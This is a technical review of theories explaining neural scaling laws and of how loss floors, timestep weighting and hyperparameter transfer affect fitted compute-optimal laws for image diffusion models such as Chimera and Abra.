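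A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text, and with P tokens that noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the greatest distance at which the model can learn anything useful, n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, the loss that remains depends on what it cannot yet see, and falls as

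(n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no adjustable constants. On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. On a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with both predictions within the margins of error when the fit to TinyStories left out the largest datasets, where the theory should fail because the models' context is limited.

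The researchers also checked the mechanism. A model's loss given n previous tokens follows a different learning curve for each n. When they rescaled the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), the curves overlapped. This overlap is less likely to occur by chance than a single matching slope.

The prediction still requires trained models. Passages of more than a few words are too varied to estimate γ by counting them, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimate it from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths. This is not circular, because γ describes how loss changes with context length, and the prediction is about how loss changes with the amount of training data. However, the tests were small. The useful distance n* reached only a few tens of tokens, while current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also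 covers only the case in which the amount of data limits performance, so it gives no exponent for model size or compute.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Both the skills theory and the language theories trace the scaling law to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a power law in the data is not always necessary. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links. At every step, the walk moved to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the points nor the moves had power-law frequencies, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially, but the loss still followed a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. When fitted to the loss as a function of the amount of data, the best exponential curve had more than 20 times the squared error of the power law.

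The data exponent on these walks averaged 0.75. A program that counted how often the walk moved from each point to each other point would reach an exponent of 1, so the exponent seems to depend partly on how transformers learn. Barkeshli and colleagues then used simplified versions of English. As the text went from word pairs to the output of a one-layer and then a two-layer language model, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.55 to 0.50, while the data exponent stayed close to 0.5. More complex text made extra parameters less effective but barely changed the effect of extra data. These exponents are not directly comparable with those of Cagnetta and colleagues, who fitted their slopes without subtracting a floor.

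Such robust power laws may come from the way networks store information. A language model represents each token with a few thousand numbers but has to represent many more words and concepts than that. It does this by giving them slightly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a small network that had to compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. They could control how much superposition the network used.

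With little superposition, a network of width m stored only the m or so most common features. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skills theory. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and its errors came from interference between them. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m. The squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. The exponent stayed close to 1 for very different frequency distributions, unless a few features were far more common than the others.

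Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/width, and the loss above its floor fell as 1/width^0.91. From the Chinchilla models, in which parameters grew as width^2.52, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the loss. These results are close to the theory's predictions, even though the theory uses almost no information about language. But real models get deeper as they get wider, and the toy network had no layers for processing what it stored. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses from width and depth probably shrink together in the models they studied, but they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. They did not derive laws for data or training time.

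Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. Power laws are probably so common because many different processes produce them, so a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for any particular process.

### Curves that bend

If several processes contribute, the slope may change when a different one becomes the bottleneck. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues took this possibility seriously in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), which replaces the single power law with segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is

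L = E + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x / x_b)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The exponent is c₀ well below x_b and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. An unexpected bend can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 in all the small runs and drops to 0.05 just beyond them. With 100 times more compute, the developers would expect the loss above the floor to fall to 63% of its value, but it would fall only to 79%.

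Exponents appear to change even within ordinary experiments. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found data exponents ranging from about 0.3 to 0.6. The separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error of the usual formula, although they had many more constants to adjust.

A more flexible curve does not solve the forecasting problem. Each bend adds three constants, and runs that all lie well below a bend contain almost no information about where it is. A broken law can therefore describe a bend that has already appeared, but is much less able to predict a future one. The simple law with a floor has done well in some large extrapolations, including OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

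Theory can suggest where to expect bends. For example, the correlations in Cagnetta and colleagues' Wikipedia text weaken at one rate up to distances of about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If their theory is right, the data exponent should change once a model has enough text to learn from longer distances. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the largest model size for which the power law holds grows exponentially with d, and the results of their teacher experiments matched this prediction. A task with a shallow slope should therefore follow its law over a wider range than a task with a steep one. This is somewhat reassuring for language, where the slopes are very shallow.

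### Scaling collapse

So far the laws have concerned the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked at whole training curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. As Chickering and colleagues explain, they divided the compute used so far by the total for the run, so that every curve went from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the estimated floor from the loss and divided by the final loss above the floor:

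ℓ(x) = [L(x) − E] / [L(1) − E]

Here x is the fraction of the run completed. The curves for different model sizes must all meet at ℓ = 1 when x = 1, but they need not agree earlier. They did agree earlier, with smaller differences between sizes than between runs of one model with different random seeds.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss above the floor is A/N^α + B/D^α, with the same exponent for parameters and data, and every model trains on r tokens per parameter. After a fraction x of its run, a model has read xrN tokens, and its loss above the floor is

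N^(−α) × [A + B / (xr)^α]

Dividing by the value at x = 1 cancels N^(−α), so models of every size follow the same curve. If α is 0.5 and the two terms are equal at the end, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after a quarter of the run. A model trained with a different r follows a different curve, so developers can use collapse to detect when a run has strayed from the intended recipe. Real training curves are more complicated than this formula, and Qiu and colleagues found that the shared curve was not a power law.

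Chickering and colleagues found the same behaviour in Abra, their family of image diffusion models. They cut off every run at 200 image tokens per parameter and rescaled the curves of six models. To measure random variation, they trained the models with 60 million, 120 million and 250 million parameters four times each, changing the starting parameters and the order of the data. The differences between these three sizes fell to the level of the random variation within the first 15% of training and stayed at or below it.

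They had no repeated runs above 250 million parameters, so they could not check collapse against random variation for the larger models. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because the noise in diffusion training could easily hide small differences between model sizes. In the 250-million-parameter run, batch-to-batch variation was 4 to 7 times as large as the improvement in the reducible loss over 10,000 updates. Still, collapse is good evidence that training an image model is regular from an early stage, not only at the end.

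### What the theories imply for images

The argument about fitting a function applies directly to diffusion models. A diffusion model predicts a smooth quantity from a noisy image, and its loss is a mean squared error, as in Sharma and Kaplan's derivation. The exponent should therefore be about 4/d, but d is hard to determine. For strong CIFAR-10 classifiers, Sharma and Kaplan cite measurements that give a d of about 8 and an exponent of about 0.5, which fits the 4/d prediction well. A generator must also reproduce the background, lighting and texture, so its d should be larger and its exponent smaller.

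Natural images also have power laws in their spectra, as Barkeshli and colleagues mention, but the theory for linear models can't derive an image generator's exponent from the spectrum of the pixels. In photographs, the variance of a pattern of light and dark falls roughly as the inverse square of its spatial frequency, which is the number of times it repeats across the picture. The number of patterns up to a frequency f grows as f², so the i-th largest variance falls as about 1/i. In the linear theory, that corresponds to an exponent of zero, and the loss falls more slowly than any power law. Image generators usually work on compressed images and learn their own features, so we can infer little from this about how well they scale.

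The skills theory applies to image diffusion models if recognizable objects, styles and textures have power-law frequencies. A model would then learn common things first and rare ones much later, while its average loss fell smoothly. The superposition theory also seems to apply, since a network has to represent many more visual features than it has dimensions, and Liu and colleagues' toy network was trained with squared error, as diffusion models usually are. But their evidence from real models comes from the directions assigned to different tokens in a vocabulary, and a diffusion transformer has no vocabulary of image tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula is harder to apply, because a diffusion model takes a noisy version of the whole image as input and does not predict one token from those before it.

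Some of the theories also bear on how to divide a compute budget. The manifold theory gives parameters and data the same exponent, so by the Chinchilla formula the best model size grows as C^a with a = 0.5. The skills theory gives

a = 1 / (2 + α)

which is 0.4 when α is 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as α becomes small. By either theory, at least half of the growth in compute should go to data. A well-tuned study of image models that found a much larger a would therefore count against both.

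Diffusion models train on pictures with many different amounts of noise, a complication that ordinary language modelling doesn't have. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to pictures changed a classifier's exponent. If a diffusion model's loss has a different exponent at each noise level, the total loss is a sum of different power laws, which curves on a log-log plot. For example, the invented sum X^(−0.5) + X^(−0.1) falls with a slope of 0.3 at X = 1 but only 0.11 at X = 10,000, where the first term, which shrinks faster, has almost disappeared. The exponent that researchers measure for a diffusion model may therefore depend on how they weight the noise levels.

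## What the loss of a diffusion model measures

A language model's loss depends directly on the probability it gives to real text. A diffusion model's loss is its average error in denoising, which depends on how much noise is used. Interpreting a scaling exponent for this loss requires knowing how much of the error a better model could remove.

### One training step

Each training step mixes a compressed image x with random noise ε, in a proportion set by the timestep t:

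x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The noise ε has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x, and its loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and v.

Suppose one number in a compressed image is 0.8, its noise is −0.5 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.475, and the velocity is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3. If the network predicts −1.1, the squared error is 0.04.

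### Why a perfect model still has a loss

The network receives only the mixture, which other images could also have produced. An image value of 0.3 with noise of 1.0 also gives 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.475, but the velocity is then 0.7 instead of −1.3. If these were the only two image values and both were equally common, the original pair would have a probability of 59.3%, because noise of −0.5 is more likely than noise of 1.0. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two velocities, about −0.49. Its average squared error is 0.97, the lowest any network can achieve on this mixture.

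To treat the general case, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, start from a standard result about averages. Let m(x_t) be the average velocity over all the combinations of image and noise that could have produced x_t, and let f(x_t) be the network's prediction. Then

average of (v − f)² = average of (v − m)² + average of (f − m)²

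Expanding the square also produces a term with (v − m)(m − f), but it vanishes because v − m averages to zero for every x_t. The first term on the right is the conditional variance of the velocity, the uncertainty that remains once the mixture is known. It does not depend on the network, so it is the floor of the loss, and training can reduce only the second term.

Cross-entropy has a floor for the same reason, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) notes that this floor depends on the prediction task as well as on the data. For a diffusion model, researchers choose much of the task, because they decide how much noise to add and how often to use each noise level.

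### A case with an exact answer

For a single number x that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², the floor has a simple formula. The velocity has a variance of 1 + s², the mixture has a variance of (1 − t)²s² + t², and their covariance is t − (1 − t)s². For normal distributions, the best prediction removes the squared covariance divided by the variance of the mixture. Subtracting this from 1 + s² leaves

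minimum loss at t = s² / ((1 − t)²s² + t²)

| Variance of the data, s² | t = 0 (clean image) | t = 0.5 | t = 1 (pure noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Any s² | 1 | 4s² / (1 + s²) | s² |

At t = 0 the network's input is the clean value, which contains no information about the noise. Its best prediction of the noise is zero, so the error is the noise variance, 1. At t = 1 the input is pure noise and the network has to predict the image, so the error is the variance of the data. When s² = 1 and t = 0.5, the mixture contains no information about the velocity, so the lowest possible error is the velocity's full variance, 2.

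Real images have a lower floor in the middle of the range because their parts are related. Suppose images vary in many independent directions, a tenth of them with a variance of 9.1 and the rest with a variance of 0.1. The average variance is still 1 and the average floor is 1 at both ends, but at t = 0.5 the floor is 0.69 instead of 2. A network that has learned which directions vary most can separate much of the image from the noise. Chickering and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Abra models. The losses were close to the floor at both ends, and most of the reducible loss was at the timesteps in between.

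The formula also shows that the loss depends on the scale of the compressed images. A different compression network could produce numbers with a different variance, which would change the floor and the loss without making the pictures easier or harder to generate.

### Loss and likelihood

Likelihood is the probability, or for images the probability density, that a model assigns to real data. A language model's cross-entropy is its negative log-likelihood per token, so training maximizes likelihood directly. Diffusion training minimizes a squared error instead. With the right weight at each timestep, this error gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, apart from terms that do not depend on the diffusion network.

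*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that weights the squared error in the estimated clean image by half the rate at which the signal-to-noise ratio falls. For the mixture above, that ratio is (1 − t)²/t², so the weight is (1 − t)/t³. Since x_t = x + tv, the error in the clean image is t times the error in the velocity, which makes the weight on the squared velocity error (1 − t)/t.

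Actual training uses different weights. Liang and colleagues and Chickering and colleagues both draw the timestep t so that ln(t / (1 − t)) follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in the first study, which puts the median timestep at 0.5, and 1.9 in the second, which puts it at 0.87.

| Timestep | Weight in the likelihood bound | Sampling density, Liang and colleagues | Sampling density, Chickering and colleagues |
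|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.24 |

In the likelihood bound, an error at t = 0.1 has 81 times the weight of an equal error at t = 0.9, where the image is noisier. Both studies report a flow-matching loss, but Liang and colleagues' loss weights the two errors equally, while Chickering and colleagues' loss gives the error at t = 0.9 more than 4,000 times as much weight as the error at t = 0.1. Even within their own study, Chickering and colleagues warn that losses at different image resolutions are not directly comparable, because they changed the distribution of timesteps with resolution.

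Researchers can choose the loss weights fairly freely because every weighting has the same ideal solution. *Time dependent loss reweighting for flow matching and diffusion models* (2025) explains this intuitively. With unlimited compute, one could train a separate model for each timestep, and multiplying each model's loss by a positive constant would not change what it learns. A real network has limited capacity and shares its parameters between timesteps, so the loss weights affect which errors it reduces first.

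They also affect the floor. According to *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026), the floor depends on the data only through how fast noise destroys information about them. The weighting determines how much the loss at each noise level counts. With one particular weighting, the floor equals the total information noise destroys between the first level and the last.

Some weightings other than the standard one still have a likelihood interpretation. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that a weighted diffusion loss combines many likelihood bounds, one for each noise level. The loss is a likelihood bound for images with noise added if its weight relative to the standard bound changes in only one direction as noise increases. Liang and colleagues' weighting does not quite meet this condition, because its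 relative weight rises until t is about 0.84 and then falls.

Whether this matters for scaling is an empirical question, and Liang and colleagues tested it by following four measures as compute increased:

- the training loss
- the loss on captioned photographs from COCO, a separate collection
- the likelihood bound
- an exact likelihood, found by running the model from a clean image to noise in 500 steps and tracking how the probability density changed

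Liang and colleagues evaluated the last three on 10,000 COCO examples, using 1,000 timesteps per example for the loss and the bound. All four curves had similar shapes and followed power laws, so the team used the training loss, which required no extra evaluation, for most of their analysis.

This is good evidence that a lower flow-matching loss goes with a higher likelihood, at least in these experiments. But the exponents are not interchangeable, because the likelihood measures leave out constant terms from the compression network, and adding or removing a constant changes the slope on logarithmic axes.

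### Estimating the floor

Researchers who fit a scaling law usually have to estimate the floor from the same losses as the exponent. Xu and colleagues found a way to calculate it from the training images alone. They work with the error in the clean image, for which the floor is

average of ‖x‖² − average of ‖best estimate of x given x_t‖²

The first term requires one pass through the images. For the second, the best estimate is a weighted average of all the training images, and an image gets more weight if less noise would turn it into x_t. The calculation is the same as in the example with 0.8 and 0.3, but with every training image as a candidate.

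The exact calculation compares every noisy image with every clean one, which takes too long for a large collection. Xu and colleagues therefore use random subsets, typically of 2,500 or 5,000 images. When there is little noise, almost all the weight belongs to the image that the noisy version came from, and a random subset will usually miss it. But if that image is always included, it appears too often and makes the denoising task look too easy, so they include it with a reduced weight.

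They checked the method on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for the exact calculation. At a noise level where estimation is difficult, their estimate of the floor was off by 4%, compared with 55% when they included the source image at full weight and 572% when they used plain random subsets. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the calculation took about a day on 2,400 processor cores.

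The floor was close to zero at low noise, rose quickly above a critical noise level and flattened out at the variance of the data. The velocity floor is this clean-image floor divided by t², so it can be 1 at t = 0 even though the clean-image floor is zero there.

Xu and colleagues then trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet. At one high noise level, they plotted the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute on logarithmic axes. The correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line, rose from 0.82 to 0.94 when they subtracted the floor. For the total loss over all noise levels, they fitted

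L = 0.3675 × F^(−0.014) + 0.015

where F is training compute in FLOPs. The correlation was 0.9917. On larger ImageNet pictures in compressed form, the exponent was again 0.014, with a floor of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.9857.

These results support using a power law with a floor, but mainly at high noise. The improvement from 0.82 to 0.94 was at a t of about 0.988, where the network's input is almost pure noise and the floor makes up much of the loss. At low noise, the floor was tiny compared with the models' actual loss, and subtracting it made little difference. The floor also matters little for the total loss, making up only 7% of the roughly 0.21 that the fitted law gives at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

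The calculated floor is also specific to one set of training images. A model could reach it only by memorizing them, which Xu and colleagues stress is not the aim. When they compared two collections of the same resolution, the floor began to rise at a lower noise level for the larger one, because each noisy picture could have come from more images. The floor for all possible images should be higher still, so subtracting the training-set floor probably leaves some error that no model could remove on new pictures.

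Captions make the method harder to apply to text-to-image models. If every training image has a unique caption, a model could in principle memorize which image belongs to which caption, which would bring the training-set floor close to zero. The floor for new images would stay well above zero, since a caption such as "a rabbit" fits many pictures.

### A different law at each timestep

Chickering and colleagues divided the timesteps into ten equal ranges and fitted a power law in compute to the loss in each. All ten fits were good, but the exponents differed. At some timesteps, additional compute soon stopped reducing the loss much, while at others the loss kept falling.

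The slopes may differ partly because none of the ten fits included a floor. Suppose the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.1 at every timestep. The measured slope will then be 0.01 where the floor is 90% of the loss and 0.08 where it is 20%. Chickering and colleagues' losses were near the floor at both ends of the range, so the slopes would vary somewhat even if the underlying exponent were the same everywhere.

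The total loss therefore mixes the different slopes of individual timesteps, so changing how often training uses each timestep can change the measured exponent even if the network, the images and the compute stay the same.

Individual loss measurements are also noisy. In the 250-million-parameter run, the variation between batches was several times the improvement over 10,000 updates. One likely reason is that all the tokens in an image share one timestep t, so a batch of 512 images contains only 512 draws of t, and a few extra draws from a difficult range can raise the average. If the noise is 5 times the improvement, averaging over about 2,500 independent batches reduces it to a tenth of the improvement.

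Chickering and colleagues avoided most of this noise by fitting losses from a separate evaluation on 100,000 samples, with the model's parameters averaged over recent updates. Liang and colleagues used a running average of the training loss instead. They found that heavy smoothing overstated the loss early in training, when it was falling fast, so they chose lighter smoothing that overstated it only slightly.

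### How one small model changes the exponent

Even with smoother losses, the fitted exponent for the Abra models depends heavily on which models the fit includes. With all six models, which range from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, the main method gives an exponent of 0.037 and a floor of 0.387. Without the smallest model, which Chickering and colleagues regard as an outlier, the exponent is 0.014 and the floor is about 0.005. Halving the reducible loss takes about 130 million times as much compute if the exponent is 0.037, and about 3 × 10²¹ times as much if it is 0.014.

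Yet the two fitted laws predict almost the same losses:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss with exponent 0.037 and floor 0.387 | Loss with exponent 0.014 and floor 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.636 | 0.635 |
| 10²¹ | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 10²² | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.536 | 0.524 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.3% over the range of the experiments, roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest run, they are still only about 2% apart. The data determine the height of the curve and its slope on logarithmic axes, which is about 0.014 for both laws at 10²¹ FLOPs. They constrain only weakly how much of the loss is floor, because a high floor with a steep decline above it produces nearly the same curve over this range as almost no floor with a shallow decline.

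Other fitting choices also change the exponent and the floor. If the fit keeps the smallest model and drops the largest, the exponent rises to 0.053 and the floor to 0.462. Another method, which finds the power-law curve that fits most closely underneath all the measured losses, gives an exponent of 0.014 and a floor of 0.008 whether or not the smallest model is included.

Several fits give an exponent of 0.014, but the loss floors they estimate are implausibly low. Many images are consistent with a given caption and a very noisy picture, and Abra's training concentrates on noisy pictures, so the true floor must be well above 0.01. The exponent of the reducible loss is therefore probably higher than 0.014. Xu and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.014, but this doesn't confirm the value because their loss uses different weights and units.

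Chickering and colleagues also tried the Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for parameters (N) and data (D). Too many combinations of constants fitted about equally well, so they did not report a result. Their experiments therefore provide no separate exponents for N and D to compare with those of language models.

### Comparing the exponents with those of language models

Kaplan and colleagues found a compute exponent of 0.050 for language models, and Liang and colleagues found 0.0273 for diffusion transformers. Neither fit included a floor, the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The diffusion exponent may be smaller because more of the flow-matching loss is irreducible, rather than because image models benefit less from compute. For Abra at 10²¹ FLOPs, the exponent for the reducible loss would be about 0.074 with a floor of 0.5 and 0.014 with a floor near zero.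 The language-model exponent lies between these two values, so we cannot tell from these losses which kind of model improves faster.

A fair comparison of exponents would need a reliable floor for each kind of model and an agreed weighting of the timesteps. The likelihood weighting is the natural candidate because it measures the loss in nats, but it emphasizes fine detail at low noise, which may not be what image developers care about most. Comparisons between models trained on the same images with the same objective are safer because the models share a floor, as *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* argues for two kinds of next-token model.

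These problems affect forecasts of the loss much less, as the two Abra curves show. They also have much less effect on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Subtracting the same floor from every loss does not change which model has the lowest loss at a given budget, so researchers can compare the allocation exponents a and b with those of language models without knowing the floor. The choice of timesteps could still change the allocation, since a larger model may help more at some noise levels than at others.

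## Compute-optimal laws fitted to image diffusion models

Three studies have estimated the allocation exponents for image diffusion models, a for parameters and b for training tokens. Liang and colleagues released the first in 2024. Two larger studies followed within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, one by Ge and colleagues at Adobe and the other by Chickering and colleagues at Luma AI.

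| | Liang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Chickering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 million to 1 billion | 55 million to 4 billion active | 60 million to 2 billion |
| Compute behind the fit (FLOPs) | 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²² |
| Image size in pixels | 256 × 256 | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
| Training settings | One set for every size | Adjusted to each size by rule | Adjusted to each size by rule |
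| Exponent a for model size | 0.568 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.495 |
| Exponent b for tokens | 0.432 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.505 |

The results of the two newer studies match the Chinchilla result for language models, that model size and data should grow about equally with compute. For 100 times the compute, Liang and colleagues' exponents give 13.7 times the parameters and 7.3 times the tokens, whereas equal growth would give 10 times each.

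An image token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in all three studies, which makes their token counts easier to compare.

### The first fit and its forecast

Liang and colleagues used 108 million captioned images and a plain transformer that reads the caption, the image and the timestep as one sequence. They chose six compute budgets, trained models with between 2 and 15 layers at each, and found the best sizes from IsoFLOP profiles. Power laws through the six best points gave

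N_opt = 0.0009 × C^0.5681

D_opt = 186.85 × C^0.4319

L = 2.3943 × C^(−0.0273)

Under this law, the loss falls slowly and has no lower limit above zero. Ten times the compute lowers it by 6%, and halving it would take about 100 billion times the compute.

The width of every network was 64 times its number of layers. When Liang and colleagues mixed in networks with a ratio of 32, the trend became hard to see. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly matters for language models, but IsoFLOP curves are so shallow that even a small effect of shape can move their lowest point.

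To test the laws, they extrapolated to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times their largest fitted budget. At that budget, the formulas give an optimal model size of about 960 million parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, and a loss of 0.63, down from 0.74 at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They trained a model with 958 million parameters, and its loss closely matched the forecast. They extrapolated about as far as Delphi did for language models, and the match is the best evidence so far that small runs can be used to forecast the loss of a large image diffusion model.

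The test run is weaker evidence for the exponent of 0.568. Liang and colleagues trained only one model at the large budget, so they could not see whether another size would have done better. Their law gives a best size of about 42 million parameters at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the best size grew as C^0.5 from there, it would reach about 660 million at the test budget, and a model of that size would probably have had almost the same loss as the one they trained. The test run also reused its training images. Its 260 billion tokens work out to about six passes over them, while most of the smaller runs used to fit the law saw each image once.

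The fitted models were much smaller than the test model. A network with 15 layers has about 166 million parameters by the usual formula of 12 × layers × width², so the upper end of the study's range seems to come from the test model alone.

Liang and colleagues also found power laws in the loss for two other published designs and for 512-pixel images, but the exponents depended on the network. In a version that feeds in the caption through separate attention layers, a was 0.54 and the loss fell as C^(−0.0385), so ten times the compute lowered it by 8.5% instead of 6%. The value of 0.568 is therefore specific to one design.

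### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Liang and colleagues trained all their models with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 1,024 images. They acknowledge that better settings for each model size could reduce the scatter and systematic bias in their curves. The two later studies tried to remove this problem with hyperparameter transfer, in which researchers tune the settings on a small model and then use a rule to convert them for larger ones.

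Conversion is needed because each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and one step of Adam, the usual optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate. These small moves tend to push the output in the same direction, so four times as many inputs produce about four times the change. A learning rate that suits a layer with 512 inputs is therefore about four times too high for one with 2,048. The standard rules, known as muP (maximal update parametrization), divide the learning rate by four in this case. They also divide the variance of the random starting weights by four, because a sum of more random terms varies more.

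Depth needs its own correction because each layer adds its result to a running total, so a network with eight times as many layers would change that total much more. To compensate, Dey and colleagues' extension of muP divides each layer's contribution by eight.

Ge and colleagues could not use a single ratio for the whole network because the parts of Chimera do not all widen together. Most of its layers use a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and every fourth layer uses full attention. Most blocks also contain 56 small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only 8 of them. Some parts of the network take the full width as input, others take a compressed version of it, and a few keep a fixed size. Their method, HeteroP, calculates a separate ratio for each group of parameters from its number of inputs.

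They tuned the base learning rate to 0.001 on a four-layer model with 22 million active parameters (those that any one token uses). To check the rules, they tried a range of learning rates on models with 20 million to 1.12 billion active parameters and on networks with 4 to 32 layers. The best base rate stayed near 0.001, moving by at most one step on their grid.

Without the rules, no single learning rate suited every size. The best rate varied sixfold with width and fell with depth, and several runs at high rates became unstable. The smallest model had the lowest best rate, 0.0001, while wider ones did best at about 0.0006. The simple argument above predicts the opposite, so it can't fully explain how this network behaves.

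### How bad settings bend the law

Bad settings can change the best model size at each compute budget only if they raise the loss more at some model sizes than at others.

The Chinchilla formula, a = β / (α + β), shows roughly how much this can matter. If α and β are both 0.32 in well-tuned models, a is 0.5, and ten times the parameters cuts the size term by 52%. Suppose instead that larger models are increasingly badly tuned, so that ten times the parameters cuts the term by only 41%. The fitted α would then be 0.23, and a would rise to 0.32 / 0.55 = 0.58. It rises because each extra parameter seems to help less, so more are needed to keep the two terms in balance.

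The bias can also go the other way. If the largest models train so badly that smaller ones outperform them, the best model size stops growing with the compute budget, and the fitted exponent *a* is too low. Determining which effect is larger requires an experiment.

Ge and colleagues ran that experiment. They repeated their image study on a matching family of models that all used the learning rate tuned on the small one, without any conversion:

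| Method | a with transfer | a without transfer | b with transfer | b without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve envelope | 0.505 | 0.588 | 0.484 | 0.392 |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.481 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.410 |

The curves without transfer were noisier, and the losses of several large models jumped late in training. The estimates from both methods shifted by 0.08 to 0.10 in the same direction, so fitting the same runs with a second method would not have exposed the problem. Extrapolating the distorted law to a budget 1,000 times larger would give a model about twice the size that the better-tuned law recommends, trained on too little data.

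### Chimera's three estimates

The main Chimera study of images used 36 runs at 29 model sizes. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup, so Ge and colleagues could treat each checkpoint of a long run as the end of a shorter one. No run went through the training images more than once. N is the number of active parameters, about a fifth of the total, and D is the number of image tokens.

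Their third estimate fits the Chinchilla formula to 696 points from the training curves:

L = 0.126 + 5.28 / N^0.315 + 33.8 / D^0.336

The first number is the fitted floor. The exponents give a = 0.336 / (0.315 + 0.336) = 0.516. The formula's median error was 0.19%, and it rose only to 0.22% when each model's losses were predicted from a fit to the other models. The fit is very close, but this check mostly tests predictions for sizes between those already in the data rather than forecasts far beyond them.

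The three estimates of a are 0.505, 0.481 and 0.516. Ge and colleagues call them independent, but all three use the same runs, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the fitting method, not that another set of runs would give the same answer. Ge and colleagues also repeatedly refitted the formula to random subsets containing 80% of the model sizes. The middle 80% of those estimates lay between 0.503 and 0.546, a range that excludes the IsoFLOP value of 0.481. Overall, a is close to one half, with an uncertainty of a few hundredths.

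Chimera's separate exponents are close to those for language. They are 0.315 for parameters and 0.336 for data, compared with 0.347 and 0.367 in Barkeshli and colleagues' fit to the Chinchilla data. If both N and D grow optimally, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.16) for Chimera and C^(−0.18) for the language models. The comparison depends on the fitted loss floors, and a different weighting of the timesteps could change Chimera's exponents. Still, judging by the one image study that fitted both terms, diffusion models seem to benefit almost as much from scale as language models do.

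Two theories of why scaling laws exist predict how the exponents for parameters and data are related. The theory that a network fits a smooth function in small pieces predicts equal exponents, and Ge and colleagues found nearly equal ones, 0.315 for parameters and 0.336 for data. If the exponents equal 4/d, where d is the dimension of the images, d would be 12 or 13, somewhat above the 8 measured for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The theory of separate skills fits less well, because it predicts a data exponent of 0.24 from the parameter exponent, well below the measured value.

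### Abra and the figure of 200 tokens per parameter

Chickering and colleagues used only six model sizes but much more compute. They trained each model on up to 400 image tokens per parameter so that the best ratio would fall well inside the range they tested. N includes all the parameters of the diffusion transformer but not those of the separate text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues' main problem with counting parameters hardly arises in these models, because the input and output layers are so small that excluding them would change the best ratio by less than 3%.

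Six sizes are too few for an ordinary IsoFLOP plot, which needs several models at exactly the same budget. Chickering and colleagues got around this by using the whole of each run:

1. They measured the loss at many points in each run and drew a smooth curve through the measurements.
2. At a chosen number of tokens per parameter, say 100, they read one loss from each model's curve and fitted a power law in compute through those losses.
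3. They repeated this for other ratios, which gave them a separate law for each.
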